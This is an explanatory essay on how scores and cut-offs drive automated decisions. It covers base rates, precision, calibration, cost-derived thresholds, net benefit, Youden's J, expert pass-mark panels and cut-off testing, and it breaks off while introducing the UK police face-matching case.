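# How AI systems behave when they act on proxy scores at unvalidated cut-offs

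## The parts of a threshold rule

A threshold rule assigns a number to a case and triggers an action when the number reaches a fixed value. Such rules are much older than computers (pass marks and blood-alcohol limits for drivers are examples), but they are also a common way for AI systems to turn predictions into actions. For example, if a hospital sets its sepsis alarm at 10% and its software gives a patient a 12% chance of sepsis, a nurse's pager goes off. The hospital wants to detect sepsis, so the alarm is useful only if the score tracks sepsis and the 10% cut-off is sensible.

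### From target to action

The target is what the system's owner cares about, such as whether a patient has sepsis or whether a defendant will commit another crime. Owners can rarely observe the target when the decision is made, so they pick a proxy, a measurable quantity used in its place. The score is the number the system gives a particular case on the proxy. The cut-off, or action threshold, is the score at which the system acts. The action is what the system does at that point, which may be anything from showing a reminder on a screen to stopping a payment.

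*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) provides a notation for threshold rules. A decision-maker, the "regulator", wants states s with a high value of the goal, G(s), but can see only a metric, M(s). The regulator therefore chooses a value c and permits the states where M(s) ≥ c. A score of at least c can be good for the person who gets it (an applicant passes) or bad (an alarm sounds), but the arithmetic is the same.

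The letter M covers both the proxy and the score, but it helps to distinguish them because each can go wrong separately. Designers of pre-trial risk tools want to predict crime, but they cannot observe all crime, so they train their models on re-arrests. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* that arrests show racial disparities even for crimes that differ little in prevalence by race, so a model can predict re-arrest well and crime badly. They describe a similar problem in health care, where some systems use medical costs as a proxy for health and so underestimate how ill Black patients are. Predicting re-arrests or costs more accurately would not fix either problem.

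Choosing a proxy and a cut-off creates an operational definition, which defines a concept by the procedure used to measure it. An engineer can define the hardness of a metal this way, by pressing a 10 mm steel ball into it and measuring the dent. Defining a "high-risk claim" as "any claim the model scores at 5% or higher" is another example. Such a definition is useful because two offices that follow it will sort the same claims in the same way. But the claims they select may not really be the risky ones. That depends on the definition's construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is supposed to measure. A consistent measurement can still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that reads five pounds heavy every morning, and philosophers have long argued over whether any procedure can fully define a concept.

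### Counting the errors

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. The base rate, the share of all cases that have the condition (here, fraud), is 1%. The office's rule flags 90 of the 100 fraudulent claims, so its true-positive rate, the share of cases with the condition that the rule flags, is 90%. (Medical writers call this sensitivity, and machine-learning researchers call it recall.) The rule also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest claims, so its false-positive rate, the share of cases without the condition that the rule flags, is 5%.

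Despite those figures, only 90 of the 585 claims the rule has flagged are fraudulent. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that have the condition, is therefore 90/585, or 15.4%. The office puts between five and six honest claimants under suspicion for every fraud it finds.

This is because honest claims outnumber frauds by 99 to one, so even a small share of the honest claims is larger than nearly all of the fraudulent ones. If the base rate rises to 10% and both error rates stay the same, precision rises to 67%. The base rate also matters in a medical example from *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), which applies ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. At a cut-off of 10%, the model flagged 578 women, 414 with a malignant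 tumour and 164 with a benign one. The false-positive rate was about 36%, seven times that of the invented fraud rule, but precision was 72% because nearly half of the women had cancer.

The share of correct decisions is a nearly worthless summary when the condition is rare: the fraud rule gets 94.95% of claims right, but a rule that flags nobody gets 99% right. The two error rates are hard for an official to use when reviewing a flagged claim, because one is calculated over fraudulent claims and the other over legitimate ones, and the official doesn't yet know which kind this claim is. Precision is easier to use here because it is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent.

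Precision can also fall between test and use. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions justified a scoring system for housing benefit with a pilot in which two of every three "high risk" cases involved a wrong payment. After three years of real use, the figure was one in three, according to *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) by Big Brother Watch, a British civil-liberties group. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), which draws on official figures released under freedom of information laws, reports that more than 200,000 people wrongly faced investigation. With the error rates of the invented example, a fall in the base rate from 10% to 2.7% would cause the same drop in precision without any change in the model. An auditor who has only the precision cannot tell whether the base rate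 fell or the model flagged a larger share of honest claims than it had in the pilot.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. It is a property of the score and does not depend on a cut-off. If the model is well calibrated and gives each of a hundred claims a 30% probability of fraud, about thirty should turn out to be fraudulent. A score can rank cases very well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and Collins's group point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the ranking of patients unchanged but put even a woman who almost certainly has cancer below the 10% line.

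### What "validated" can mean

Developers and buyers often settle the matter by calling a model "validated". Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, complain that the term is ill defined, that researchers use it inconsistently, and that readers may wrongly take it as a sign of approval for clinical use. The bar can be very low. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, mention models that earn the label because a measure of ranking came out above 0.7 or 0.8, a criterion for which they find no scientific basis. The word runs together at least four questions:

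- Does the score measure the target?
- Are its probabilities calibrated?
- Are the error rates at this cut-off known?
- Does acting at this cut-off do more good than harm?

A score can pass the questions about measurement and calibration even when the cut-off fails the other two. Suppose the benefits office has an excellent model and is choosing between two cut-offs on its score. The model learned from accurate records, so it does measure fraud, and its probabilities are calibrated. It gives 60 claims a probability of 75%, and 45 of them are fraudulent. It gives 525 claims about 8.6%, and 45 of those are fraudulent. The remaining 9,415 claims get about 0.1% and contain the last ten frauds.

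| Cut-off | Frauds flagged | Honest claims flagged | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 495 | 90% | 5% | 15.4% |
| 50% | 45 | 15 | 45% | 0.15% | 75% |

Filling in this table required counting how many claims the model places at each score, because calibration does not supply those counts. An office that picked 5% because it sounded cautious may never have counted them. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) explain that a risk model has no single sensitivity, or true-positive rate, because it changes with the cut-off. In the data they used for ADNEX, raising the cut-off from 6% to 50% lowers the true-positive rate from 98% to 76% and the false-positive rate from 39% to 10%. They note that researchers quite often report a sensitivity without naming the cut-off.

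The table is not enough to show which cut-off is better, because that depends on the action. Suppose the office suspends payment on every flagged claim, and stopping one fraud does five times as much good as suspending one honest household does harm. At the 5% cut-off, the office stops 90 frauds but suspends 495 honest households, which does as much harm as stopping 99 frauds does good, so the rule does more harm than good. At 50%, it stops 45 frauds and does harm equal to the value of stopping three. If the office instead sends a letter asking for one more document, and each letter to an honest household does a fiftieth as much harm as stopping a fraud does good, the lower cut-off is clearly better. It stops 90 frauds and does harm equal to the value of stopping about ten. The score is equally good in all these cases. Wynants and colleagues give a formula for calculating a cut-off from relative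 values like these, but someone has to state the values first.

People often choose cut-offs for convenience. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* discusses medical guidelines that favour memorable figures, such as 3.5 mg/dL for creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, in two standard intensive-care risk calculators. If the best point for treatment differs from the round number, patients whose values fall between the two bear extra risk, even if the laboratory measures the marker accurately.

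A threshold rule can do harm even when its score is accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) studies rules that treat a patient when the predicted outcome f(x) exceeds a threshold λ. In its hypothetical example, a hospital wants to spare dying cancer patients pointless radiotherapy, so it treats only those predicted to live longest. The model bases its predictions on how fast the tumour grows, and it is accurate because patients with fast-growing tumours do die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the rule withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped. Those patients die even earlier, which makes the model better at separating the two groups, and anyone who checked only how well it ranks patients would judge the deployment a success.

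The same authors also prove that, in their simplified setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start acting on it is useless for decisions, because its use has left the outcomes unchanged. How widely this applies depends on whether the action changes the predicted outcome. Radiotherapy changes survival, but reviewing a benefit claim doesn't change whether the claim was fraudulent when it arrived. The benefits office could therefore, in principle, have a score that stays calibrated and a rule that does good.

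A poorly calibrated score can also be useful to act on. ADNEX was not well calibrated in the 894 women: 23% more of them had cancer than its probabilities implied. Acting on it was still better than giving advanced surgery to every woman or to none, at every cut-off between 5% and 40%, the range that clinicians from several countries had thought reasonable. Good calibration is evidence about the score, and Van Calster and colleagues state in their 2024 guidance that good ranking and good calibration do not justify claiming that a model can aid decisions about surgery.

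A cut-off is validated when somebody has measured its consequences on cases like those it will be used on and judged them acceptable, having stated how bad each kind of error is. A cut-off that meets this demanding standard in one hospital or year may not meet it in another.

### Applying a cut-off and optimising to pass it

So far, the rule has not affected the claims that the office scores. Goodhart's law concerns what happens when it does: a measure tends to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises it. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated the original version in 1975, writing about British monetary policy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in which "target" has its everyday sense of something to aim at.

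A system that only applies a cut-off makes fairly manageable errors. Some cases score high partly by luck, so the cases above the cut-off are on average less extreme in the goal than in the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the simplest Goodhart effect and note that it occurs with every imperfect metric. An office can still measure its error rates by reviewing a random sample of claims on both sides of the cut-off. Those rates will stay roughly right until the mix of claims or the way of recording them changes.

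Optimisation breaks that link between the test and later use. Suppose that 60 of the 90 fraudsters whom the rule used to catch learn which answers raise their score and change them. The rule now flags 30 frauds along with the same 495 honest claims. The true-positive rate has fallen from 90% to 30% and precision from 15.4% to 5.7%, although the model and the cut-off are unchanged. Last year's test was accurate when the office ran it, but the rule has since changed how fraudsters answer. Something similar can happen when an AI model is being scored and its developer trains it until it passes the test.

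Some formal work deliberately blurs this distinction. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law (2025)* represents all optimisation as looking only at cases where the proxy score M exceeds a cut-off m, then letting m grow. A fixed cut-off is then one point on a path towards extreme optimisation. This is convenient for studying what happens to the goal as optimisation pressure rises, but the mechanism still matters to someone running a threshold rule. Moving a badly placed cut-off can fix the problem, but it will do little about fraudsters who have learned to score like honest claimants.

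## How a cut-off is chosen

Choosing a cut-off means deciding how many false alarms (flagged cases that lack the condition) to accept to avoid one miss (an unflagged case that has it). Decision theory gives a formula that needs only a probability and the relative harm of the two mistakes. Many people who set cut-offs instead keep a software default, maximise a statistical index, count how many cases their staff can handle, or ask a panel of experts. Most of these methods still imply a judgement about relative harm, even if nobody has stated one.

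### Deriving the cut-off from costs

Suppose that a false alarm costs a, a miss costs b, and correct decisions cost nothing. The unit can be pounds, deaths or anything else that makes sense for both mistakes. If a case has the condition with probability p, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, because acting is a mistake only when the condition is absent. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pb. Acting is at least as good as doing nothing when pb ≥ (1 − p)a, which rearranges to

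p ≥ a/(a + b).

The best cut-off, t, is a/(a + b), where a is the harm from a false alarm and b is the harm from a miss. It depends only on the ratio of a to b. If the two mistakes are equally bad, t is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, t is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1.

The formula also works in reverse. A cut-off of t on a calibrated probability implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital that sets its sepsis alarm at 10% is treating a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless page, even if nobody there intended that. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* applies the same reasoning to cholesterol-lowering statins. A suggested starting point for treatment is a 7.5% risk of cardiovascular disease, which implies that missing a future patient is about 12 times as bad as treating someone who would have stayed well.

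*Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation* explains why a cut-off implies a relative weight for missed and unnecessary treatment. A doctor who treats everyone above a risk of z and nobody below it ought to be indifferent about treating a patient at exactly z, and that indifference determines the weight. A 10% cut-off implies that failing to treat a patient who needs treatment is nine times as bad as treating one who doesn't. This weight describes the rule, but it is much weaker evidence of what the person who chose the rule wants. Someone who picked 10% because it is a round number has no such nine-to-one preference.

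Correct decisions can have costs too. Wynants and colleagues therefore use a longer formula with all four outcomes:

t = (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP + C_FN − C_TP − C_TN),

where the subscripts stand for false positives, true negatives, false negatives and true positives. They apply it to ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, and measure cost as the percentage of women who die or suffer severe illness. They put this at 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer that surgeons treat in time, 5 for an unnecessary operation and 0 for a benign tumour that doctors leave alone. Catching a cancer is thus worth 95 − 15 = 80, and the cut-off is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. In the short formula, then, b should be the difference that acting makes to someone who has the condition. It should not be the whole harm of the disease, since treatment doesn't remove all of it.

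The derivation assumes that p is calibrated, but in the same ADNEX data it wasn't. If a missed cancer and a false alarm are equally harmful, the formula gives a cut-off of 50%, but the cut-off that produced the fewest mistakes in those patients was 31%. The error rates that Wynants and colleagues report at the two cut-offs imply that about six in ten of the women between 31% and 50% had cancer. The model's probabilities were too low in that range, so a doctor who trusted them would have left too many women below the cut-off. Part of the gap between the two cut-offs may also be due to chance. Wynants and colleagues warn that a cut-off fitted to one sample may not be the best one in another, especially when the samples are small.

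It also assumes that somebody knows the costs and that they are the same for every case. Suspending a benefit payment hurts a household with no savings more than one with plenty, but the formula uses the same value of a for both. Finally, it assumes the owner can act on any number of cases. An office with two investigators may be unable to look at every claim above the ideal cut-off.

### Scoring a rule by its net benefit

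Stated costs can be used to judge an existing rule as well as to place a new one. In 2006, Vickers and Elkin proposed a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

Here TP is the number of cases the rule flags correctly, FP is the number it flags wrongly, and n is the total number of cases. The factor t/(1 − t) equals a/b, so it puts false alarms on the same scale as misses. A rule that flags nobody scores zero. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin wanted a measure that would be more informative about a model's usefulness than ranking or calibration, without the work of a full decision analysis.

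The invented benefits office's rule flags 90 fraudulent and 495 honest claims out of 10,000. If a missed fraud is nine times as bad as a false accusation (t = 0.1), the net benefit is 0.0090 − 0.0495/9, or +0.0035. The rule then does as much good as stopping 35 frauds per 10,000 claims without accusing anyone wrongly. If a missed fraud is four times as bad (t = 0.2), the net benefit is 0.0090 − 0.0495/4, or −0.0034, and the office would do better to flag nobody.

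The sign changes where a miss is 5.5 times as bad as a false accusation, which corresponds to a t of 15.4%. This equals the rule's precision because, as rearranging the formula shows, a rule beats flagging nobody exactly when its precision is higher than t. Readers can use this to check any system whose precision is public. In the pilot of Britain's housing-benefit scoring system, two in three flagged cases involved a wrong payment, so flagging was worthwhile if missing a wrong payment was more than half as bad as a needless investigation. In real use the figure was one in three, so missing a wrong payment had to be more than twice as bad for flagging to be worthwhile.

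### The default of 0.5 and the middle of the scale

Classification software commonly answers "yes" when the estimated probability reaches 0.5. This cut-off can be implicit, as in *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek, 2024), which classifies cases by whether a neural network's raw output is above or below zero. Zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5 under the usual conversion. For a calibrated score, 0.5 is the right cut-off only if false positives and false negatives are equally bad. Wynants and colleagues point out that choosing the cut-off with the fewest misclassifications makes the same assumption, and that it is rarely appropriate in medicine.

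When the condition is rare, the default cut-off of 0.5 can make a model useless, because hardly any case reaches it. One example involves Give Me Some Credit (GMSC), a public data set of about 150,000 borrowers from a 2011 competition. *A Descriptive Study of Variable Discretization and Cost-Sensitive Logistic Regression* (2018) reports that 6.68% of them were seriously behind on their debts. Sabu, S and Krishnan (2026), in *PAR*, used the data to test a tool that suggests to rejected applicants what they could change to win approval. The test needed a cut-off to determine which applicants counted as rejected. A cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected almost every applicant, because most of the scores were near zero.

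They therefore held back a fifth of the training data, tried every cut-off from 0.01 to 0.99 on it and kept the one that scored best on Youden's J index. They repeated this for each division of the data, and the average cut-off was 0.06. A cut-off of 0.5 implies that a miss costs the same as a false alarm, while 0.06 implies that it costs nearly 16 times as much. That ratio came from the index, and no lender had asked for it.

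The midpoint of a scale is even harder to justify as a cut-off than 0.5. Suppose a manager acts at 5 on a risk scale from 0 to 10. Because the score isn't a probability, nobody can say what the cut-off implies about the relative harm of misses and false alarms without counting how often cases that score 5 have the condition. If 2% do, acting at 5 treats a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm. If 80% do, it treats a false alarm as four times as bad as a miss.

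### Youden's J and other indices

One way to choose a cut-off is to pick the value where Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, is highest. Youden wrote in 1950 that the index treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable. *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease*, which compares ways of setting a cut-off on a memory and thinking test, also says that J gives the two mistakes equal weight.

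Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that maximising J treats the two kinds of error as equally bad only when half of the cases have the condition. J gives equal weight to one percentage point of each rate, even when those points represent very different numbers of people. In the benefits office, one point of the true-positive rate is one fraud, while one point of the false-positive rate is 99 honest claimants. Maximising J therefore treats a missed fraud as 99 times as bad as a false accusation. In general, the implied ratio is the number of people without the condition divided by the number with it. Putting that ratio into the cost formula shows that, on a calibrated score, the cut-off that maximises J is the base rate.

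Smits compares two invented groups of 120 people. A quarter of one group is ill and three-quarters of the other, and the test has the same error rates in both. J gives the same cut-off for both groups, but using it counts one missed patient as equal to three false alarms in the healthier group, and one false alarm as equal to three missed patients in the sicker group. A doctor who considers the two mistakes equally bad would choose a different cut-off for each group. Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist caring differently about a missed lung cancer in a man than in a woman just because the disease is more common in men.

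Smits notes that J suits some screening programmes, where the disease is rare and a positive result means only a visit to the doctor, so it is reasonable to weight misses heavily. Smits objects to using J by default, without checking whether the base rate produces a sensible weighting of misses against false positives.

The base-rate result also raises the question of what the scores in the GMSC example predict. Sabu and colleagues describe them as probabilities of acceptance. About 93% of the borrowers in the data did not fall seriously behind, so if acceptance means being a good borrower, calibrated scores should average about 0.93 and maximising J should give a cut-off near that figure. Scores near zero and a cut-off of 0.06 are what one would expect if the model was predicting serious delinquency, which is what the original data record. In that case, the applicants below the cut-off,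 whom the experiment treats as rejected, would be the safest borrowers, and a cut-off of 0.5 would approve almost everyone. Sabu and colleagues don't say enough about the labels to settle this. An index such as J can be maximised whichever outcome the scores predict, so the calculation would not reveal a mix-up. If someone had been required to write down what a miss was and how bad it was, the direction of the score would have been hard to overlook.

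Other indices imply other ratios. Developers often maximise the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) analyses this choice in a simple model where the scores of people with and without the condition form two bell curves one standard deviation apart. If 1% of people have the condition, the cut-off that maximises F1 catches 14% of them, with a false-positive rate of 2%. If 0.1% have it, the cut-off that maximises F1 catches 3% of them. By the paper's formulas, the cut-off that maximises J catches 69% at any base rate, but it also flags 31% of the people without the condition.

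With the same model and the same people, the choice of index determines whether the system misses six cases in seven or flags nearly a third of healthy people. The paper calls both results unsatisfactory and proposes adjustable indices that lie between J and some of the common alternatives. Each has a parameter, d, that sets how much the cut-off can respond to the base rate. This avoids the extremes, but someone still has to choose d, which is harder to explain to a patient than a ratio of harms.

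A cut-off can also be chosen to match the base rate. The Parkinson's comparison includes one at which the share of people flagged equals the share who have the condition, which makes the numbers of false positives and false negatives about equal. This works well for estimating how common a condition is, because the errors cancel out. But a decision about one patient can still be wrong, and the study warns against using either this cut-off or J for screening or diagnosis.

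### Budgets, staffing and vendors

Some developers start by setting a limit on the false-positive rate. *Development of Gene Expression-Based Random Forest Model for Predicting Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy Response* describes a model that predicts whether chemotherapy before surgery will eliminate a breast tumour. Its developers capped the false-positive rate at 10%. They reasoned that a woman wrongly predicted to respond may lose the chance of another treatment, while doctors can reassess a woman wrongly predicted not to respond.

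This argument is sensible, but it shows only which mistake is worse, not why the limit should be 10%. The developers also chose 10% because it was comparable to an existing ultrasound-based method. Even with a fixed limit, precision rises and falls with the base rate.

Other offices work down the list from the highest score until their staff run out of time. If investigators can handle k claims, the office takes the k with the highest scores, and the cut-off is the lowest score among them. As long as time is short, the office doesn't need a cost ratio, because each investigation takes up one slot and the slots should go to the claims most likely to be fraudulent.

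The ratio matters again when staff have time to spare. Suppose the benefits office can handle 585 claims and considers a missed fraud nine times as bad as a false accusation. Its 60 highest-scoring claims each have a 75% chance of being fraudulent. The next 525 each have a chance of about 8.6%, which is below the 10% minimum implied by the nine-to-one ratio. The office should therefore stop at 60 and use the spare staff time for other work. Flagging all 585 would catch 45 more frauds but falsely accuse another 480 people.

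Setting the cut-off to fill the available slots also makes it depend on the length of the queue, so an office may flag a claim in a quiet week that it would have ignored in a busy one. Queues can change how much harm an error does, too. Wynants and colleagues observe that a false positive does more harm where waiting lists for specialists are long, because it delays treatment for someone who needs it.

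A buyer who keeps the vendor's cut-off adopts the vendor's assumptions about the base rate and how harmful each kind of error is, often without knowing what they were. The best cut-off also depends on the action. Wynants and colleagues note that invasive surgery typically calls for a higher risk threshold than an MRI scan. A vendor that ships a cancer model with one cut-off has chosen it for at most one of those uses, so a hospital that uses the model for both needs a second cut-off.

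### Asking a panel of experts

The methods described so far need records that show which cases had the condition. Examiners usually have no record of which candidates were truly competent, so they ask experts instead. In the United States, the sponsor of a high-stakes test needs a study to support a pass mark such as 70% if it wants the mark to survive a legal challenge.

A well-known procedure is named after William Angoff, an American specialist in testing who described it in 1971. It works as follows:

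1. The sponsor recruits a panel, typically of 5 to 15 people who know the subject and the kind of candidate who takes the test.
2. The panel agrees on a description of the minimally competent candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass.
3. For each question, each panellist estimates what share of such candidates would answer correctly.
4. The sponsor averages the estimates for each question and adds up the averages. The total is the pass mark.

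If the averages on a four-question test are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, the pass mark is 2.6 out of 4, or 65%. Many panels use a modified version in which panellists take the test themselves, see real candidates' results and each other's estimates, and then revise their own estimates over several rounds.

This procedure has no step for judging how bad it is to fail a competent nurse or to pass an incompetent one. The pass mark is a borderline candidate's expected score, so such a candidate has roughly an even chance of failing. Panellists may still consider the harm from each mistake when they imagine the borderline candidate, and may expect more of a borderline surgeon than of a borderline gardener, but the method doesn't record this. A sponsor who thinks one mistake is much worse than the other has to adjust the pass mark afterwards.

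Another procedure also implies a cost ratio. Teachers classify their students as competent or not competent, all the students take the test, and the sponsor sets the pass mark where the two groups' score distributions cross. If each curve shows the percentage of its own group at each score, Youden's J is normally highest at the crossing point. The sizes of the two groups then affect the implied cost ratio but not the pass mark.

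In *Standards and Criteria* (1978), the American education researcher Gene Glass argued that every method he knew of for setting a pass mark was either openly arbitrary or rested on arbitrary premises. He accepted that people sometimes have to make arbitrary decisions, but thought these could do damage and that less arbitrariness was safer. He trusted comparisons, such as whether this year's pupils read better than last year's, more than judgments that a pupil was or wasn't competent.

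A later procedure relies on a premise of the kind Glass had in mind. The panel goes through the questions from easiest to hardest and places a bookmark at the point up to which a borderline student would have at least a two-in-three chance of answering each one correctly. Nothing about competence requires that fraction, and a different one could move the pass mark.

James Popham, another specialist in educational testing, replied to Glass in the same year. He pointed out that "arbitrary" can mean either capricious or based on somebody's judgement. Pass marks are certainly arbitrary in the second sense, but that doesn't mean a well-informed panel that works carefully is being capricious.

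Popham is right to distinguish judgement from caprice, and the distinction defeats the argument that any pass mark based on judgement is worthless. But it doesn't show that a particular panel has avoided caprice, which a sponsor can check by giving a second panel the same instructions. If the second panel's pass mark is ten points higher, the candidates who scored between the two marks passed or failed because of who was on the panel. Glass's criticism also applies to the cost formula, since somebody has to choose the ratio of nine to one. The formula's advantage is that outsiders can argue with that choice. A claimant who knows nothing about statistics can dispute the view that missing one fraud is as bad as nine false accusations, but would struggle to dispute a pass mark of 2.6 out of 4.

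*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) suggests that people rejected by an algorithm should be able to submit altered versions of their applications. A 58-year-old engineer, for example, could change her graduation year and see whether her score rises. If a change that ought to be irrelevant moves her by more than 15 percentile points in the ranking, she would have grounds for an appeal. The proposal is a useful test of Popham's distinction because Stewart explains where the 15-point cut-off came from.

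Stewart argues that a shift of 15 places in a pool of 100 is likely to affect who gets selected. It is also well above the noise, since informal tests suggest that scores vary by 2 to 5 points between inputs that mean the same thing, though Stewart admits that no peer-reviewed work has validated this estimate. Stewart considers a trigger of 10 points too burdensome because it would send about 40% of the altered applications to review. A trigger of 20 points would send about 8% but might miss legitimate complaints.

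These reasons are real, but they support the number only loosely. Thresholds of 10, 15 and 20 points are all well above the estimated noise, so that estimate gives no basis for choosing between them. The choice therefore rests mostly on the workload figures, which don't measure how many reviews would find a genuine fault. The same proposal has a trigger of just over 5 points for applicants close to the pass mark. That is at the top of the estimated noise range, so some appeals might be triggered by noise alone. Stewart tells readers to calibrate the thresholds for each domain rather than adopt the illustrative figures, and suggests 10 to 12 points for employment and 18 to 20 for content moderation because the stakes differ. That warning could easily be lost if someone copies the 15 into a regulation without the explanation.

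### When the costs are unknown or disputed

One objection to the cost formula is that nobody knows a and b. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast radiotherapy, states that the profit from a true positive and the loss from a false positive are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. *Decision curve analysis revisited* adds that their ratio is typically subjective and varies between doctors and between patients.

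Official bodies also disagree about where to set a cut-off. According to Wynants and colleagues, American cardiology guidelines lowered the risk threshold for preventive treatment in 2013, and a later guideline from the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force raised it. They cite detailed analyses of harms and benefits that find even the raised threshold too low.

Decision curves are a partial answer. Instead of settling on one ratio, the analyst calculates net benefit for every ratio that a reasonable person might hold and plots the results against t, along with the results of flagging everyone and of flagging no one. In a standard curve, as *Decision curve analysis* explains, t both decides which cases the model flags and sets the weight on false positives. An office that is comparing two existing policies can keep their cut-offs fixed and vary only the weight. For the invented benefits office,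 which is choosing between cut-offs of 5% and 50%, this gives:

| t | How many times as bad a miss is as a false accusation | Flag at 5% | Flag at 50% | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | +0.0064 | +0.0044 | −0.0421 |
| 0.1 | 9 | +0.0035 | +0.0043 | −0.1000 |
| 0.2 | 4 | −0.0034 | +0.0041 | −0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.0405 | +0.0030 | −0.9800 |

Flagging at 5% is better than flagging at 50% only if a missed fraud is more than about 10.7 times as bad as a false accusation. A councillor who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad and a minister who thinks a missed fraud is ten times as bad should therefore both vote for 50%. The table also shows that a cut-off with a positive net benefit isn't necessarily the best one. If a missed fraud is nine times as bad as a false accusation, flagging at 5% is better than flagging nobody, but flagging at 50% is better still.

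To find a reasonable range of cut-offs, Wynants and colleagues suggest asking how many false positives someone would tolerate, at most, to find one true positive. A person who would accept 16 unnecessary operations to detect one ovarian cancer has a cut-off of 1/(1 + 16), or about 6%. A more risk-averse person might go down to 1%, and for a severe illness the upper limit is rarely above 50%, since people generally consider a missed case worse than a false alarm. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* evaluates its model at 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. The lowest of these is above the usual rate of bleeding after the operation, 0.8% to 3.5%, and the highest is below the point where the model's developers thought that failing to intervene would be unreasonable.

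Sometimes even a range is unnecessary. Smits argues that a rough judgement about which mistake is more important to avoid can be enough, and that a test in early development doesn't need a cut-off. Its developers can study how well it separates the two groups and choose a cut-off once they know what the test is for.

Decision curves help less when the best option changes within the range of ratios that people hold. If the councillor puts the ratio at 5 and the minister at 15, they can see from the curves that their disagreement matters, but someone with the authority still has to choose. The curves also cannot represent the view that no number of caught frauds could justify accusing an innocent family, because no point on the horizontal axis corresponds to it.

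The method also adds up harms without regard to who suffers them. In the benefits office, false accusations harm claimants and missed frauds harm taxpayers, and the officials who set the ratio may belong to only one of those groups. Wynants and colleagues similarly note that doctors and patients tend to value outcomes differently in medicine, and they consider the patients' views ultimately more important.

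## How a cut-off is tested

Even when people agree on how bad each kind of error is, they can find out how many errors a cut-off will produce only by measuring. In a full test, they fix the cut-off in advance, compare it with the alternatives, try it on outside data, run the system alongside current practice without acting on its results, and measure outcomes after launch. Britain's police have a detailed laboratory test of the face-matching software in their national database but much weaker records of what happens when officers use it. Information missing from those records was central to their argument over the software's cut-off.

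### From a fixed cut-off to a live system

Testers should write down the cut-off, the action it triggers and the results that would count as failure before they look at the test data. Suppose a benefits office tries 99 cut-offs on a few hundred old claims and keeps the one with the highest net benefit. Some cut-offs will look better than they are because a few frauds happened to score just above them, and picking the best performer favours those cut-offs. Choosing the cut-off before seeing the test data removes this bias, though the cut-off may still be a poor one.

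A threshold sweep recomputes the rule's results at every possible cut-off, which shows what the office would gain or lose by changing its own. For example, it might show that raising the cut-off from 5% to 6% would spare 200 honest households and miss one more fraud. To decide which cut-off is best, the office also needs the relative harms that go into the cost-ratio formula. If it adopts a new cut-off because of the sweep, it needs fresh claims to measure the new error rates, since it has again chosen a cut-off based on how well it performed on the existing data.

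Testing a cut-off on data from another place or a later period shows whether its error rates depend on the people and records the developers happened to have. The hard part is often finding out the truth about each case. A benefits office usually knows whether a claim was fraudulent only if somebody investigated it, and investigators pick claims that already look suspicious, so the office also needs to investigate a random sample of the rest.

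In a silent trial, the system scores real cases as they arrive, while staff work without seeing the scores. A hospital can learn how many sepsis alarms would sound per shift, how often a missing blood test prevents the software from producing a score, and whether alarms would come before or after doctors start antibiotics. An alarm that comes after treatment has started still counts as a true positive, but it is too late to prompt that treatment. Because nobody acts on the scores, they can't change the outcomes the hospital uses to judge them. This also means the trial can't show how nurses would respond after dozens of alarms in one night.

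Testing whether acting on the score leaves people better off requires a live system. The most convincing test randomly assigns wards or offices to use the system or not, because a before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of everything else that changed. Records are harder to interpret after launch, because a patient who gets antibiotics promptly due to an alarm may never develop sepsis, which makes the alarm look like a mistake.

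### The police face-matching test

The Police National Database combines records from the United Kingdom's police forces. Officers can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, with about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software scores each stored photograph for similarity to the suspect's picture and returns the highest-scoring ones, leaving out any below the cut-off. A score of 0.80 does not mean there is an 80% probability that the two pictures show the same person.

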